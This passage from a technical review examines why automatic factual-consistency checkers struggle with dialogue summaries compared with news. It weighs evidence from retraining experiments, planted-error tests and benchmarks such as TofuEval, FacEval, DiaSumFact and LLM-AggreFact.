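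A second test used T5 models trained to summarize each kind of text. People counted the errors in 250 of the XSum summaries and 250 of the SAMSum summaries. A good measure should correlate negatively with the number of errors. The strongest negative correlation was −0.17 on XSum, for BERTScore, and −0.14 on SAMSum, for SummaQA. FEQA, which had reacted clearly to planted entity errors, had correlations of 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum. Most of the other coefficients could be due to chance. None of the ten measures was a good guide to the number of errors in real summaries, whether of news or of chats.

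The human labels may partly explain the low agreement with automatic scores. On 30 XSum summaries, three in-house annotators reached an alpha of only 0.32, and two of them reached 0.44. A single annotator then labeled the rest. The annotators consulted outside knowledge bases for less obvious cases, so some labels reflect whether a claim is true rather than whether the source supports it. They also gave incoherent summaries the highest error level.

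### What a low correlation leaves open

None of these studies was designed to find out why a checker does worse on dialogue, and we can't work out the cause from their figures. For example, FactCC's fall from 0.74 to 0.46 might be domain shift, since the checker learned from news sentences, or it might equally come from chat evidence being spread over several turns. The two studies also used different summarizers, which made different errors, and different raters, who had different rules for settling disagreements.

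Random rating errors largely cancel out at the system level, because each system's rating is an average over 100 texts and two or three people. Averaging doesn't remove habits that the raters share, though. If all three students marked down summaries that left things out, the averages contain that tendency in full.

A correlation also lumps every kind of error together. Gao and Wan's students gave scores from 1 to 5 without recording what was wrong, so the ratings can't show whether a checker fails on swapped speakers, missing words or jokes. Chen and Yang had marked such difficulties in 100 SAMSum chats two years earlier, but nobody in these studies sorted the correlations by difficulty, which would have been an easy way to narrow down the cause. Even that would only show, for example, that checkers do worse on chats with many pronouns, which might also be longer or have more speakers. Testing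 an explanation takes an experiment that changes one thing, such as the checker's training text or the kind of error in the summary, and keeps everything else the same.

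## Experiments that plant errors or retrain the checker

If a checker does badly on chats only because it was trained on news, training it on chats should fix the problem. Any trouble that remains must come from something else, such as evidence spread over several turns. Several groups have run this kind of experiment since 2022, but checkers learn best from summaries in which people have marked the errors, and few such summaries of conversations exist. Ramnath and colleagues, for example, consider training a detector for the errors on their list but note that this would take much more human annotation. Most groups have therefore planted errors in correct summaries, and a checker can learn to find those without getting better at finding real ones.

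### Retraining BARTScore and CTC on conversations

In 2022, Huang and colleagues suspected two causes for BARTScore's low correlation with human ratings on SAMSum. The model had been trained on news, and it had been trained only on good summaries, so it had not learned to give wrong ones a low probability.

To address the problem of training on news, Huang and colleagues used conversations from the discussion site Reddit as training data. These conversations have no summaries, so they had the language model T0 write several for each one. They kept the summary with the highest ROUGE-L score against the conversation, to keep it close to the source. In other runs they trained on SAMSum's own chats and human-written summaries, about a tenth as much data. They also retrained CTC, the checker that estimates whether the source supports each word.

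To supply bad examples, they altered SAMSum's reference summaries in two ways. They shuffled names and other entities of the same type, or they blanked out one entity of each type and had BART fill the gap. They also had a BART model trained on XSum write summaries of the chats by random sampling, which produces a lot of invented material. BARTScore then learned from both sound and faulty summaries, with a different loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each:

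$$L_S=\begin{cases}-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } S \text{ is sound}\\[4pt] -\alpha\sum_{t\in N}\log\big(1-p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big) & \text{if } S \text{ is faulty}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is token $t$ of summary $S$, $N$ is the set of positions of the wrong tokens, and $\alpha$ is a weight set to 0.1. A planted name adds 0.07 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.001 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore lowers the probability of the wrong name and does not penalize the rest of the faulty summary.

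The table gives the Spearman correlations with human ratings of SAMSum summaries:

| Training data | BARTScore | CTC |
|---|---|---|
| News only, as released | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Reddit conversations | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| SAMSum | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| SAMSum with planted errors | 0.34 | – |

Most of BARTScore's gain came from the change of training text. Planted errors added less than 0.02, even when all three kinds were combined. Shuffled entities helped most and invented summaries least, but these differences were even smaller.

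On CNN/DailyMail, the ordinary BARTScore correlates with human ratings at 0.38, which is 0.20 higher than on SAMSum. Retraining on SAMSum with planted errors cut this gap to 0.04. Domain shift probably accounts for less than the four-fifths of the gap that this result suggests, because the SAMSum ratings come from *CONFIT*, whose annotators counted missing information as an error. A model trained on SAMSum's reference summaries learns what such summaries usually include as well as how they are phrased, and some of the gain may come from learning what they include. The Reddit run avoids this problem because its summaries came from T0, and it closed about two-fifths of the gap.

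CTC's fall is harder to interpret. Its training procedure generates its own negative examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the ones it generates from dialogue are poor. If so, the result shows that this retraining failed, but not whether domain shift caused CTC's original low score.

### FacEval

In the same year, Wang and colleagues planted errors to test summarizers rather than summaries. Their method, FacEval, measures how often a summarizer gives a higher probability to a correct summary of a chat than to a faulty one.

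The sound summaries are the reference summary and paraphrases of it, made by machine translation as for FactCC. Rules then turn each sound summary into faulty ones:

- **Speaker swap:** the program finds the speakers' names by the colon that follows each name in the chat, and exchanges them in the summary.
- **Pronoun, entity, date and number swaps:** it replaces the item with another of the same type from the chat.
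- **Negation:** it adds "not" to a verb or removes it.

In one of Wang and colleagues' chats, Fiona asks Jonathan what she should give her father for his fiftieth birthday. After a speaker swap, Jonathan is the one who doesn't know what to give.

The summarizer's score for each version, $GS$, is the average log probability of its tokens given the chat, which is the BARTScore formula. For $K$ chats, with $M$ sound summaries $S_m$ and $N$ faulty summaries $\hat{S}_n$ of chat $D_i$, the summarizer's result is

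$$FS = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[GS(S_m\mid D_i) > GS(\hat{S}_n\mid D_i)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the sound summary scores higher and 0 otherwise. A chat with two sound and three faulty summaries gives six comparisons. If the sound summary scores higher in five of them, the chat contributes 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

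On speaker swaps, the larger version of BART scored 84% and the smaller one 79%, while the two versions of T5 scored 80% and 70%. The larger T5 did better on pronouns (88%), negation (87%) and dates (85%). It did worse than on speaker swaps only for numbers (68%), but the test had just 98 of those, compared with 2,100 speaker swaps. Wang and colleagues conclude that speaker information is a major challenge for dialogue summarizers. Likelihood checkers rely on the same probabilities, so one built on the smaller T5 would rate the summary with the wrong speakers at least as high as the correct one in about three comparisons out of ten. The test had no news version, so we can't tell whether swapped speakers in a chat are harder than swapped names in an article.

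### What the FacEval comparison can show

Wang and colleagues tested whether FacEval ranks summarizers correctly by training BART and T5 on data of decreasing quality, which gave them summarizers whose true order they knew. In one set of runs, they used from 5% to 100% of the SAMSum training data. In the other, they replaced a growing share of the training examples with ones whose chats they had corrupted using the same rules. They trained 164 summarizers in eight series, then computed the Spearman correlation between the known order and the order that each measure produced.

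The researchers also tested FactCC. They give no figures for the released version, which was trained on altered news sentences, because they found it incapable of making predictions for dialogue. They then trained a new version on chats, using FacEval's rules to plant the errors. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the four series of each type.

| Measure | Less training data | Corrupted training data | All |
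|---|---|---|---|
| FacEval | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FactCC, retrained | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| FEQA | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Wang and colleagues retrained FactCC on new data but also replaced its BERT model with T5, so its improvement from useless to 0.875 overall is weaker evidence for domain shift than it seems. The test also favors the retrained FactCC. It did best on the summarizers with corrupted training data, and the same rules corrupted that data and planted the errors in FactCC's training data. FacEval has the same advantage, and beats ROUGE-2 only on those summarizers.

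ROUGE-2 does not check consistency, yet it comes within 0.02 of FacEval overall. Worse training makes summarizers worse in many ways at once, so any measure of general quality can rank them. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether a measure detects factual errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be better, but say there were too few dialogue summarizers and annotations to provide them. FEQA does fail the test, which they attribute to its question-generation and answering models being optimized for documents.

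### Finding real errors in DiaSumFact

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues gave detectors a harder job. For each sentence in DiaSumFact, their human-annotated dataset, a detector had to decide whether there was an error and, if so, of what type. They scored each type by F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of a detector's alarms that are right and recall $R$ is the share of actual errors that it catches. Macro F1 is the plain average over the types, so a rare error counts as much as a common one.

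QAFactEval and DAE, both developed on news, do not output error types, so Zhu and colleagues added rules to derive them. When QAFactEval finds an unsupported phrase, the rules assign an error type based on the phrase's grammatical role. For instance, an unsupported subject counts as an entity error and an unsupported time as a circumstance error. For DAE, the type depends on the kind of grammatical link that the source does not support.

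Zhu and colleagues also built two detectors. One is a BERT classifier trained on dialogue data with 75,000 planted errors of each type. They planted the errors by replacing names, pronouns and verbs in reference summaries with others from the same chat or from elsewhere in the dataset, and by changing "because" to words such as "so" to reverse causes.

The other, EnDeRanker, needs no labeled errors. It takes a name, noun phrase or verb from the summary sentence, replaces it with comparable items from the chat, and uses the BARTScore formula to rank the resulting sentences. If the original ranks too low, EnDeRanker reports an error. It missed the error in "Frank will go mushroom picking with Avril." The chat was about horse racing, which ranked first, but mushroom picking ranked second, within the third-place cut-off.

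The table gives F1 scores on real errors. All rows are from Zhu and colleagues except the last, which is for a detector that calls every sentence correct. That row is calculated from the dataset's counts, since 853 of the 1,340 sentences contain no error.

| Detector | No error | Entity | Circumstance | Predicate | Coreference | Other | Macro F1 | Macro F1, errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
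| QAFactEval | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| DAE | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| BERT, planted errors | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| EnDeRanker, BART tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| EnDeRanker, BART tuned on SAMSum | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
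| Calls every sentence correct | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Including the "no error" class inflates the detectors' published macro F1 of about 0.25. Without that class, QAFactEval falls to 0.16 and DAE to 0.14. No detector matches the last row in the "no error" column. Combining several detectors raised the "no error" score to 0.80, but macro F1 only to 0.26.

The detectors fail partly because of their design. QAFactEval can't detect a wrong verb, and DAE's rules don't cover every type of error. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same test on news, so their results show that the detectors do badly on conversation, but not that they would do better on news.

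### Why retraining helped in one test and hardly in the other

Zhu and colleagues tested domain shift directly by running EnDeRanker with three summarizers, each in a version tuned on CNN/DailyMail and a version tuned on SAMSum. Switching to the SAMSum version raised macro F1 from 0.22 to 0.24 with BART and from 0.21 to 0.24 with T5, but didn't raise it with Pegasus. Scores varied by about as much across the five parts of the test data.

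The small gains were mainly on verb and pronoun errors. F1 on coreference errors rose from 0.12 to 0.21 with BART and from 0.06 to 0.14 with T5, though both figures varied a lot between test sets. F1 on entity errors, which include acts credited to the wrong person, hardly changed in any pair. These results don't rule out domain shift, since 583 of the 1,340 sentences come from meeting summaries, and SAMSum chats are not much like meetings.

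By contrast, BARTScore's correlation with human ratings nearly doubled after training on SAMSum, although both experiments use the same formula. This is probably because BARTScore compares different summaries, whereas EnDeRanker compares versions of one sentence that differ in a single phrase. A model trained on chat summaries gives a higher probability to text phrased like one. This helps when summaries differ in style and content, but matters much less when every candidate has nearly the same wording. If so, retraining taught the model more about what a chat summary looks like than about how to work out who did what.

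### Planted errors and real ones

The BERT classifier was trained on dialogue, so a shift from news to chats can't explain its poor result on real errors. It reached 98% accuracy on new planted errors, but its macro F1 on real ones was 0.24. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but the drop is still large, since the classifier's F1 was at most 0.29 on any type of real error.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between synthetic and real errors. Inserting a randomly chosen verb or name often makes an odd sentence, which a classifier can reject without using the chat. A summarizer's own mistakes usually read well because they are phrases to which a language model assigned high probability in that context. The classifier's "no error" training examples were also SAMSum's reference summaries, some of which contain errors.

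This gap also appears outside dialogue. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The paper still suggests that planted errors can rank models. If that holds for summaries, a test like FacEval could rank summarizers correctly while misrepresenting how many errors they make.

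In *Mycelium*, their review of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish three sources of errors. Natural errors occur when a model does its ordinary task, and synthetic errors come from deliberate alteration. The third kind falls in between and occurs when a model works under conditions chosen to cause errors, such as answering a question without the text it needs. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

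Training on planted errors can carry over to real ones, though. *HalluPeer* (2026) used a language model to insert errors of set types into scientific peer reviews, trained a detector on them, and tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B, found all 20 of the errors that people had identified. With so few cases, a 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from 83% to 100%. It also had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms for 20 real errors. Still, this is far better than the BERT classifier managed on dialogue. Qwen3-32B is a much larger model, and errors written by a language model may be more realistic than random swaps. *HalluPeer* changed both the model and the way errors were planted, so we can't say which mattered more.

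In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluator based on GPT-5.2 on assistants' answers to questions about meetings. They planted factual errors in 239 correct answers, and the evaluator caught 91.6% of them. Of the real failures it found in the assistants' answers, 16% were speaker misattributions. It may have missed other misattributions, and we can't infer how many from its performance on planted errors.

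### Resolving pronouns before the check

Another way to separate the causes is to remove one difficulty from the text and see how much the checker improves. Several experiments have done this with pronouns, but the checkers compared chat replies with written evidence, not summaries with chats.

Entailment classifiers are particularly weak here because annotators of standard training pairs assume that both sentences are about the same people and events. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined cases in which a classifier predicted entailment or contradiction even though the evidence came from the wrong Wikipedia page. Its annotators added an "ambiguous" label for pairs in which, for example, "he" might or might not be the person in the claim. A classifier without that label can treat "he" in a chat as whichever man the summary names.

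In *BiCon-Gate* (2026), Park and Zubiaga used DialFact, a dataset of conversational replies that a checker must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or neither. About 42% of the replies contain a pronoun. They edited the replies in stages, first expanding contractions, then adding punctuation, then correcting capitals, and finally replacing pronouns with the names or phrases they stood for. They ran the same entailment model at each stage. The table shows its macro F1 in percent, first with the correct evidence supplied and then with a passage retrieved by a search system.

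| Form of the reply | Correct evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| Tidied | 61.2 | 22.9 |
| Tidied, pronouns replaced | 61.9 | 20.7 |
| Pronouns replaced only where a test allows | 62.9 | 23.2 |

Tidying changed almost nothing, which fits the view that informal spelling is among the least serious difficulties of chat. Replacing pronouns helped a little when the model was given the right evidence, mostly with replies that the evidence supports. With retrieved evidence, it made the results worse. The search improved, with the share of relevant evidence that came up as the first result rising from 53.5% to 55.5%, but the model got much worse at recognizing refuted replies. A wrong replacement changes the claim the model checks. Park and Zubiaga cite earlier results on the same dataset in which replacing pronouns also improved document search but slightly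 reduced verdict accuracy.

The remedy is the test in the last row. An entailment classifier compares the rewritten reply with the original reply and its chat, in both directions, and the program keeps the rewrite only if the two seem to mean the same. Just under half of the rewrites passed. Having a language model (Qwen2.5-14B) do all the editing in one step gave worse results than leaving the replies unedited, with a macro F1 of 56.9 on the correct evidence.

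Even the best version gained less than two points with the correct evidence and still mislabeled 36% of replies. Pronouns in the reply therefore explain only a small part of the model's errors, at least with these methods of replacing them.

Retraining can also introduce new mistakes with pronouns. Park and Zubiaga's *Better Scores, Worse Grounding* (2026) compares six entailment-style models before and after training on conversational data. The test cases are replies with a pronoun whose referent can be recovered from the text. Macro F1 rose in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by more than 50 points. However, in every comparison, the trained model mislabeled some replies that it had labeled correctly before training. These replies made up between 3.1% and 12.5% of the cases examined. In one of them, "it" refers to a diet under discussion, and the evidence repeats the phrase "Paleolithic diet".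 After training, the model changed its verdict from "refuted", which was correct, to "supported".

To see what the models relied on, Park and Zubiaga hid words in the evidence or in the chat and measured how far their support for the correct label fell. In 17 of 18 comparisons, newly wrong cases depended more on the evidence, relative to the chat, than cases that stayed right. This suggests that some of the improvement came from matching words in the evidence instead of following the conversation. The pattern is consistent but weak, since the 95% interval includes zero in 11 comparisons. An attempted repair corrected 17 of 163 newly wrong cases but made at least 51 of 704 that had stayed right wrong.

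Conversation also includes remarks that don't need support from the source. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) gives the example reply "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Its annotators call this faithful to a source describing the two as similar, but a strict entailment classifier rejects it because the source doesn't mention love. The paper's remedy was to add harmless phrases like this to the training pairs and keep the labels unchanged.

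In dialogue summarization, the small talk and most of the pronouns are in the chat, not in the summary being checked. The summary names "Lilly" and "Marshall", so the checker has to work out who "my" and "me" refer to in the chat. These experiments rewrote the reply or retrained on it, and a two-point gain there doesn't show how much a checker would gain if every pronoun in the chat were resolved.

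## Benchmarks that put news and conversation through the same test

Most of the experiments so far tested checkers only on conversation, so a low score could mean that conversation is hard or that checking is hard. Telling which requires running the same test on both conversation and news. TofuEval, a widely used benchmark for summaries of long conversations, contains no news, but a later benchmark includes its data alongside news summaries, and two others cover both kinds of text. Their results don't all agree.

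### TofuEval

Tang and colleagues built TofuEval in 2024 from 50 MediaSum interviews and 50 MeetingBank council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. A language model named three topics for each transcript. Five models from 2023 were then each told to summarize every topic in under 50 words. They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models, Vicuna-7B and the 7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions of WizardLM. After discarding outputs that weren't summaries, the researchers had 1,479 summaries with 3,966 sentences.

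Professional linguistic annotators labeled every sentence and wrote an explanation for each one they marked inconsistent. Agreement between them was modest, with a kappa of 0.42 on interviews and 0.34 on meetings. Most disagreements arose because an annotator had marked a sentence inconsistent for some other fault, such as being off topic. The researchers therefore reviewed the explanations and withdrew the mistaken labels. This review could not catch errors that the annotators had missed, because those had no explanations.

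Annotators also labeled each topic as main, if it was central to the conversation, or marginal, if the speakers only touched on it. About three quarters were main topics. The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that contained an error.

| Summarizer | Interviews, main | Interviews, marginal | Meetings, main | Meetings, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 36.8 |
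| WizardLM-7B | 29.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 42.4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4 | 27.2 | 15.8 | 25.4 |
| WizardLM-30B | 14.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| All five | 17.5 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 27.8 |

Among summaries on main topics, 37.2% of those for interviews and 30.4% of those for meetings had at least one error. For marginal topics, the rates were 46.0% and 43.6%. When a transcript barely mentioned the requested topic, the open models tended to add information from their own knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less. Instead, it wrote about something else in the transcript or occasionally stated that the speakers had not discussed the topic.

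The same division into main and marginal topics also strongly affects checkers, but in the opposite direction. The next table gives balanced accuracy on single sentences, in percent, where 50 is chance. AlignScore is an entailment-style checker trained on 4.7 million examples. For the four specialized checkers at the top of the table, Tang and colleagues chose the cut-offs using other TofuEval conversations.

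| Checker | Interviews, main | Interviews, marginal | Meetings, main | Meetings, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| SummaC, trained version | 67.6 | 73.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| QAFactEval | 53.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| AlignScore | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.0 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 61.9 |
| WizardLM-30B | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
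| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |

No checker reached 70% on main topics, which are what most readers want summarized, and QAFactEval was barely better than chance on interviews. GPT-4 scored higher on marginal topics than on main ones, by 15 points for interviews and 23 for meetings, although the summaries of marginal topics contained more errors.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how differently the checkers fail. On main topics in interviews, GPT-4 missed 68.8% of the faulty sentences but wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the correct ones. AlignScore missed 37.9% and wrongly flagged 23.9%. In 100 such sentences with the average error rate of 17.5%, GPT-4 would flag about seven, five or six of them correctly, and miss 12 faulty ones. AlignScore would flag about 31, 11 of them correctly. Rerunning GPT-4 would not have helped much, because its verdicts across three runs agreed at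 a kappa of 0.90 or more.

### Which errors the checkers caught

Tang and colleagues explain the gap between main and marginal topics by the type of error. They sorted the faulty sentences into seven types: extrinsic (invented) information, misreferencing (attaching a property or event from the transcript to the wrong person or thing), opinions stated as fact, faulty reasoning, wrong tense or modality, contradictions and slight shifts of meaning.

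The better checkers all caught extrinsic information fairly well, although GPT-3.5 Turbo found only half of it, about 30 points less than the specialized checkers. The language models did much worse than the specialized checkers on the other error types. Summaries on marginal topics contain far more extrinsic information, so they have more of the errors that checkers are good at finding. An action attributed to the wrong person is harder to spot because, like Kurt's reversed phone call, it uses material from the conversation.

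Some errors take a little arithmetic or close reading to detect. One summary says General Motors, Ford and Daimler Chrysler plan to cut a combined 300,000 jobs, but the figures in the interview are 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which add up to 100,000. Another says airlines blame the weather and labor problems for their delays "but experts disagree". The expert in the transcript, Terry Trippler, accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. That sentence draws only on the interview, and three of the four facts it combines are right.

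The explanation by error type is plausible, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis and did not compare main and marginal topics for errors of the same type. When a weak model writes a sentence about a subject the transcript barely mentions, the sentence may also contain several errors, which gives a checker more chances to notice one.

TofuEval therefore shows that the checkers of 2023 did badly on the main content of long conversations, but it can't show that they would have done better on news.

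### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small checker of the same name and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that covers both news and dialogue summaries. The benchmark pools ten existing sets of human-labeled statements, each paired with a source text, and uses the same fixed cut-off for all of them. Two of the sets are the test portions of TofuEval, which contain dialogue summaries. Two others contain summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, drawn from nine earlier annotation studies including FactCC, SummEval and FRANK. The benchmark's public leaderboard now includes an eleventh set.

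The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The 2024 rows are from *MiniCheck*, and the Qwen3-32B row is from *HalluGuard* (2025). The 2026 rows are from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which copied the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026 and added its own system. Jev and Nimble are among the "decision models" that several companies released in 2026. These models answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text.

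| Checker | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | MediaSum interviews | MeetingBank meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version (2024) | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| QAFactEval (2024) | 54.3 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| AlignScore (2024) | 52.4 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| MiniCheck, largest version (2024) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 65.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 82.4 |
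| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (2026) | 67.2 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 83.7 |
| Nimble-v4-max (2026) | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 |

Of the 18 checkers tested in 2024, 16 did worst on CNN/DailyMail, a news set, and best on MeetingBank, a set of meetings. The same is true of all six leading systems that Hobbs and Hinson list from the leaderboard. Those six average 66.6% on CNN/DailyMail, 73.7% on MediaSum, 77.3% on XSum and 81.2% on MeetingBank, so conversation was not harder than news on these four sets.

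Progress has also been surprisingly small. The six leaders of November 2026 score 2.3 points higher than the GPT-4 of January 2024 on interviews, 1.3 higher on meetings and no higher on CNN/DailyMail. They are probably not the most capable models available, since the four whose sizes the leaderboard gives have between 9 and 27 billion parameters. But Hobbs and Hinson also tried an unnamed general-purpose frontier model on a sample from all eleven sets, and it averaged 79.6%, almost the same as the leaderboard's best. In a separate test, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 78.6% overall for Jev (95% interval 77.6% to 79.6%).

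### What MiniCheck's training data shows

MiniCheck's developers designed its training data so that checking a claim requires combining evidence scattered across sentences. They took claims from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5 split each one into simple facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, then worked all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence of a pair can produce a document that no longer supports the claim, but GPT-4 found that 53% of these documents still did, and the developers discarded those. A second method removed one sentence at a time from news articles and checked which facts in a summary still had support. The two methods gave 14,000 examples, and 21,000 harder examples came from an existing entailment dataset.

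None of these 14,000 examples drew on conversation, but they raised the largest MiniCheck model from 54.1% to 73.6% on interviews and from 55.6% to 77.3% on meetings. The gain on XSum was smaller, from 59.4% to 74.3%. This suggests that a checker can get better at conversation by training on written text whose evidence is spread out.

Much of the gain from the 14,000 examples, though, comes from fitting the model's scores to the fixed cut-off of 0.5. When the researchers chose a cut-off for each set, the average loss from leaving the examples out was 6 points instead of 15.

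*MiniCheck* also tested whether it helps to rewrite each summary sentence so that it makes sense alone. GPT-4 changed a third of the TofuEval sentences. With these rewrites, its accuracy as a checker went from 71.4% to 71.5% on interviews and from 79.9% to 79.2% on meetings. Pronouns in the summaries apparently don't cause the difficulty, which fits the small gains from replacing pronouns in chat replies.

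### Why CNN/DailyMail comes out hardest

The four sets differ in more than their source texts, as the figures for their test portions show:

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 558 | 558 | 726 | 772 |
| Average words in the source | 563 | 370 | 922 | 915 |
| Average words in the item to check | 58 | 25 | 21 | 22 |
| Share of items that are inconsistent | 10% | 49% | 24% | 19% |

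A CNN/DailyMail item is a whole summary of several sentences, while a TofuEval item is one sentence. One wrong word makes the whole summary inconsistent, and a checker has to find it among 58 words. TofuEval shows how much this can matter. GPT-4 scored 56.6% when it judged whole summaries of the main topics in meetings, and 74.7% when it judged the sentences separately and rejected a summary if any sentence failed.

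Splitting the items also helps at least some checkers on CNN/DailyMail. When *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 break each item into simple facts and check them one by one, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.1% there but fell slightly on the other three sets. On CNN/DailyMail, the simple version of SummaC gained 11 points and AlignScore gained 13, but MiniCheck's largest model lost four.

Hobbs and Hinson report the biggest gain. Their system, GauntletScore, splits a statement into parts, asks up to three models closed questions about them, and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. It reached 76.5% on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 67.1% and 65.8% for two of its models when each judged the whole summary alone. On the other three sets, it scored between 0.8 points lower and 4.8 points higher than those two models. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes the system, and they set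 its rules using other items from the same benchmark.

However, splitting may not be the cause. The published averages imply that the third model, the frontier model mentioned above, trailed the full system by only about 2 points on CNN/DailyMail when judging whole summaries alone. The low CNN/DailyMail scores on the leaderboard may therefore be partly due to the weakness of small decision models.

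The CNN/DailyMail score is uncertain because only about 56 of the 558 items are inconsistent, and those items determine half of the balanced accuracy. The 95% interval extends roughly 7 points on either side of the score. Sampling error could explain the 7-point gap between CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, but not the 15-point gap between CNN/DailyMail and MeetingBank.

The age and quality of the summarizers also matter. The news summaries come from BART-like models trained on the dataset they summarize. On CNN/DailyMail, these models copy heavily and make few errors, which appear inside otherwise accurate text. On XSum they invent a great deal, and invented material is easier to catch. Four of the five TofuEval summarizers are open chat models, and a quarter of TofuEval's topics are marginal ones that lead summarizers to invent material. The TofuEval scores in the table combine main and marginal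 topics. On main topics alone, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 64.9% on interviews and 67.5% on meetings, about the same as the 66.7% that a later version scored on CNN/DailyMail. The marginal topics therefore account for much of why the conversations look easier to check.

None of the four sets includes a summary by a model released after 2023. According to *MiniCheck*, earlier work on the news data found that errors by newer summarizers were harder to detect than errors by older ones. If that trend has continued, current summaries of both news and conversation are harder to check than the ones in these sets.

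### Faulty labels in the news data

Poor label quality affects CNN/DailyMail most. The corrections by Seo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the best possible score on the original labels. Their CNN/DailyMail sample had 47 items labeled as supported and 47 labeled as unsupported. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous items, 62 items counted as supported, so about 15 or more of the 47 "unsupported" labels must have been wrong. A perfect checker would pass those 15 items and flag at most 32 of the 47 items labeled as unsupported, or 68%. Even if it passed every item labeled as supported, its balanced accuracy would be at most 84%.

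The same reasoning gives a limit of 94% for both MediaSum and MeetingBank, because the number of supported items rose from 50 to 56. These are all upper limits, so the true ceilings may be lower for conversations as well as news. But the 10-point difference between the news and conversation limits is larger than the gap between CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum on the leaderboard.

One of the ambiguous CNN/DailyMail items depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same team. A model that links the nickname to Manchester United accepts the summary, but an annotator who doesn't know the nickname may reject it.

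News annotators also overlook errors. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) examined 101 news summaries that were labeled consistent but that GPT-4 had called inconsistent. For 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation correctly identified at least one error. Laban and colleagues concluded that at least 6% of the labels in that collection were wrong.

Correcting benchmark labels changes how accurate checkers appear in general. Across Seo and colleagues' sample from 14 benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro F1 rose from 76.0 to 86.0 after they fixed wrong labels and removed ambiguous items. For this reason, some newer work, such as *InFi-Check* (2026), uses their cleaned version of the TofuEval sets.

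### SummEdits

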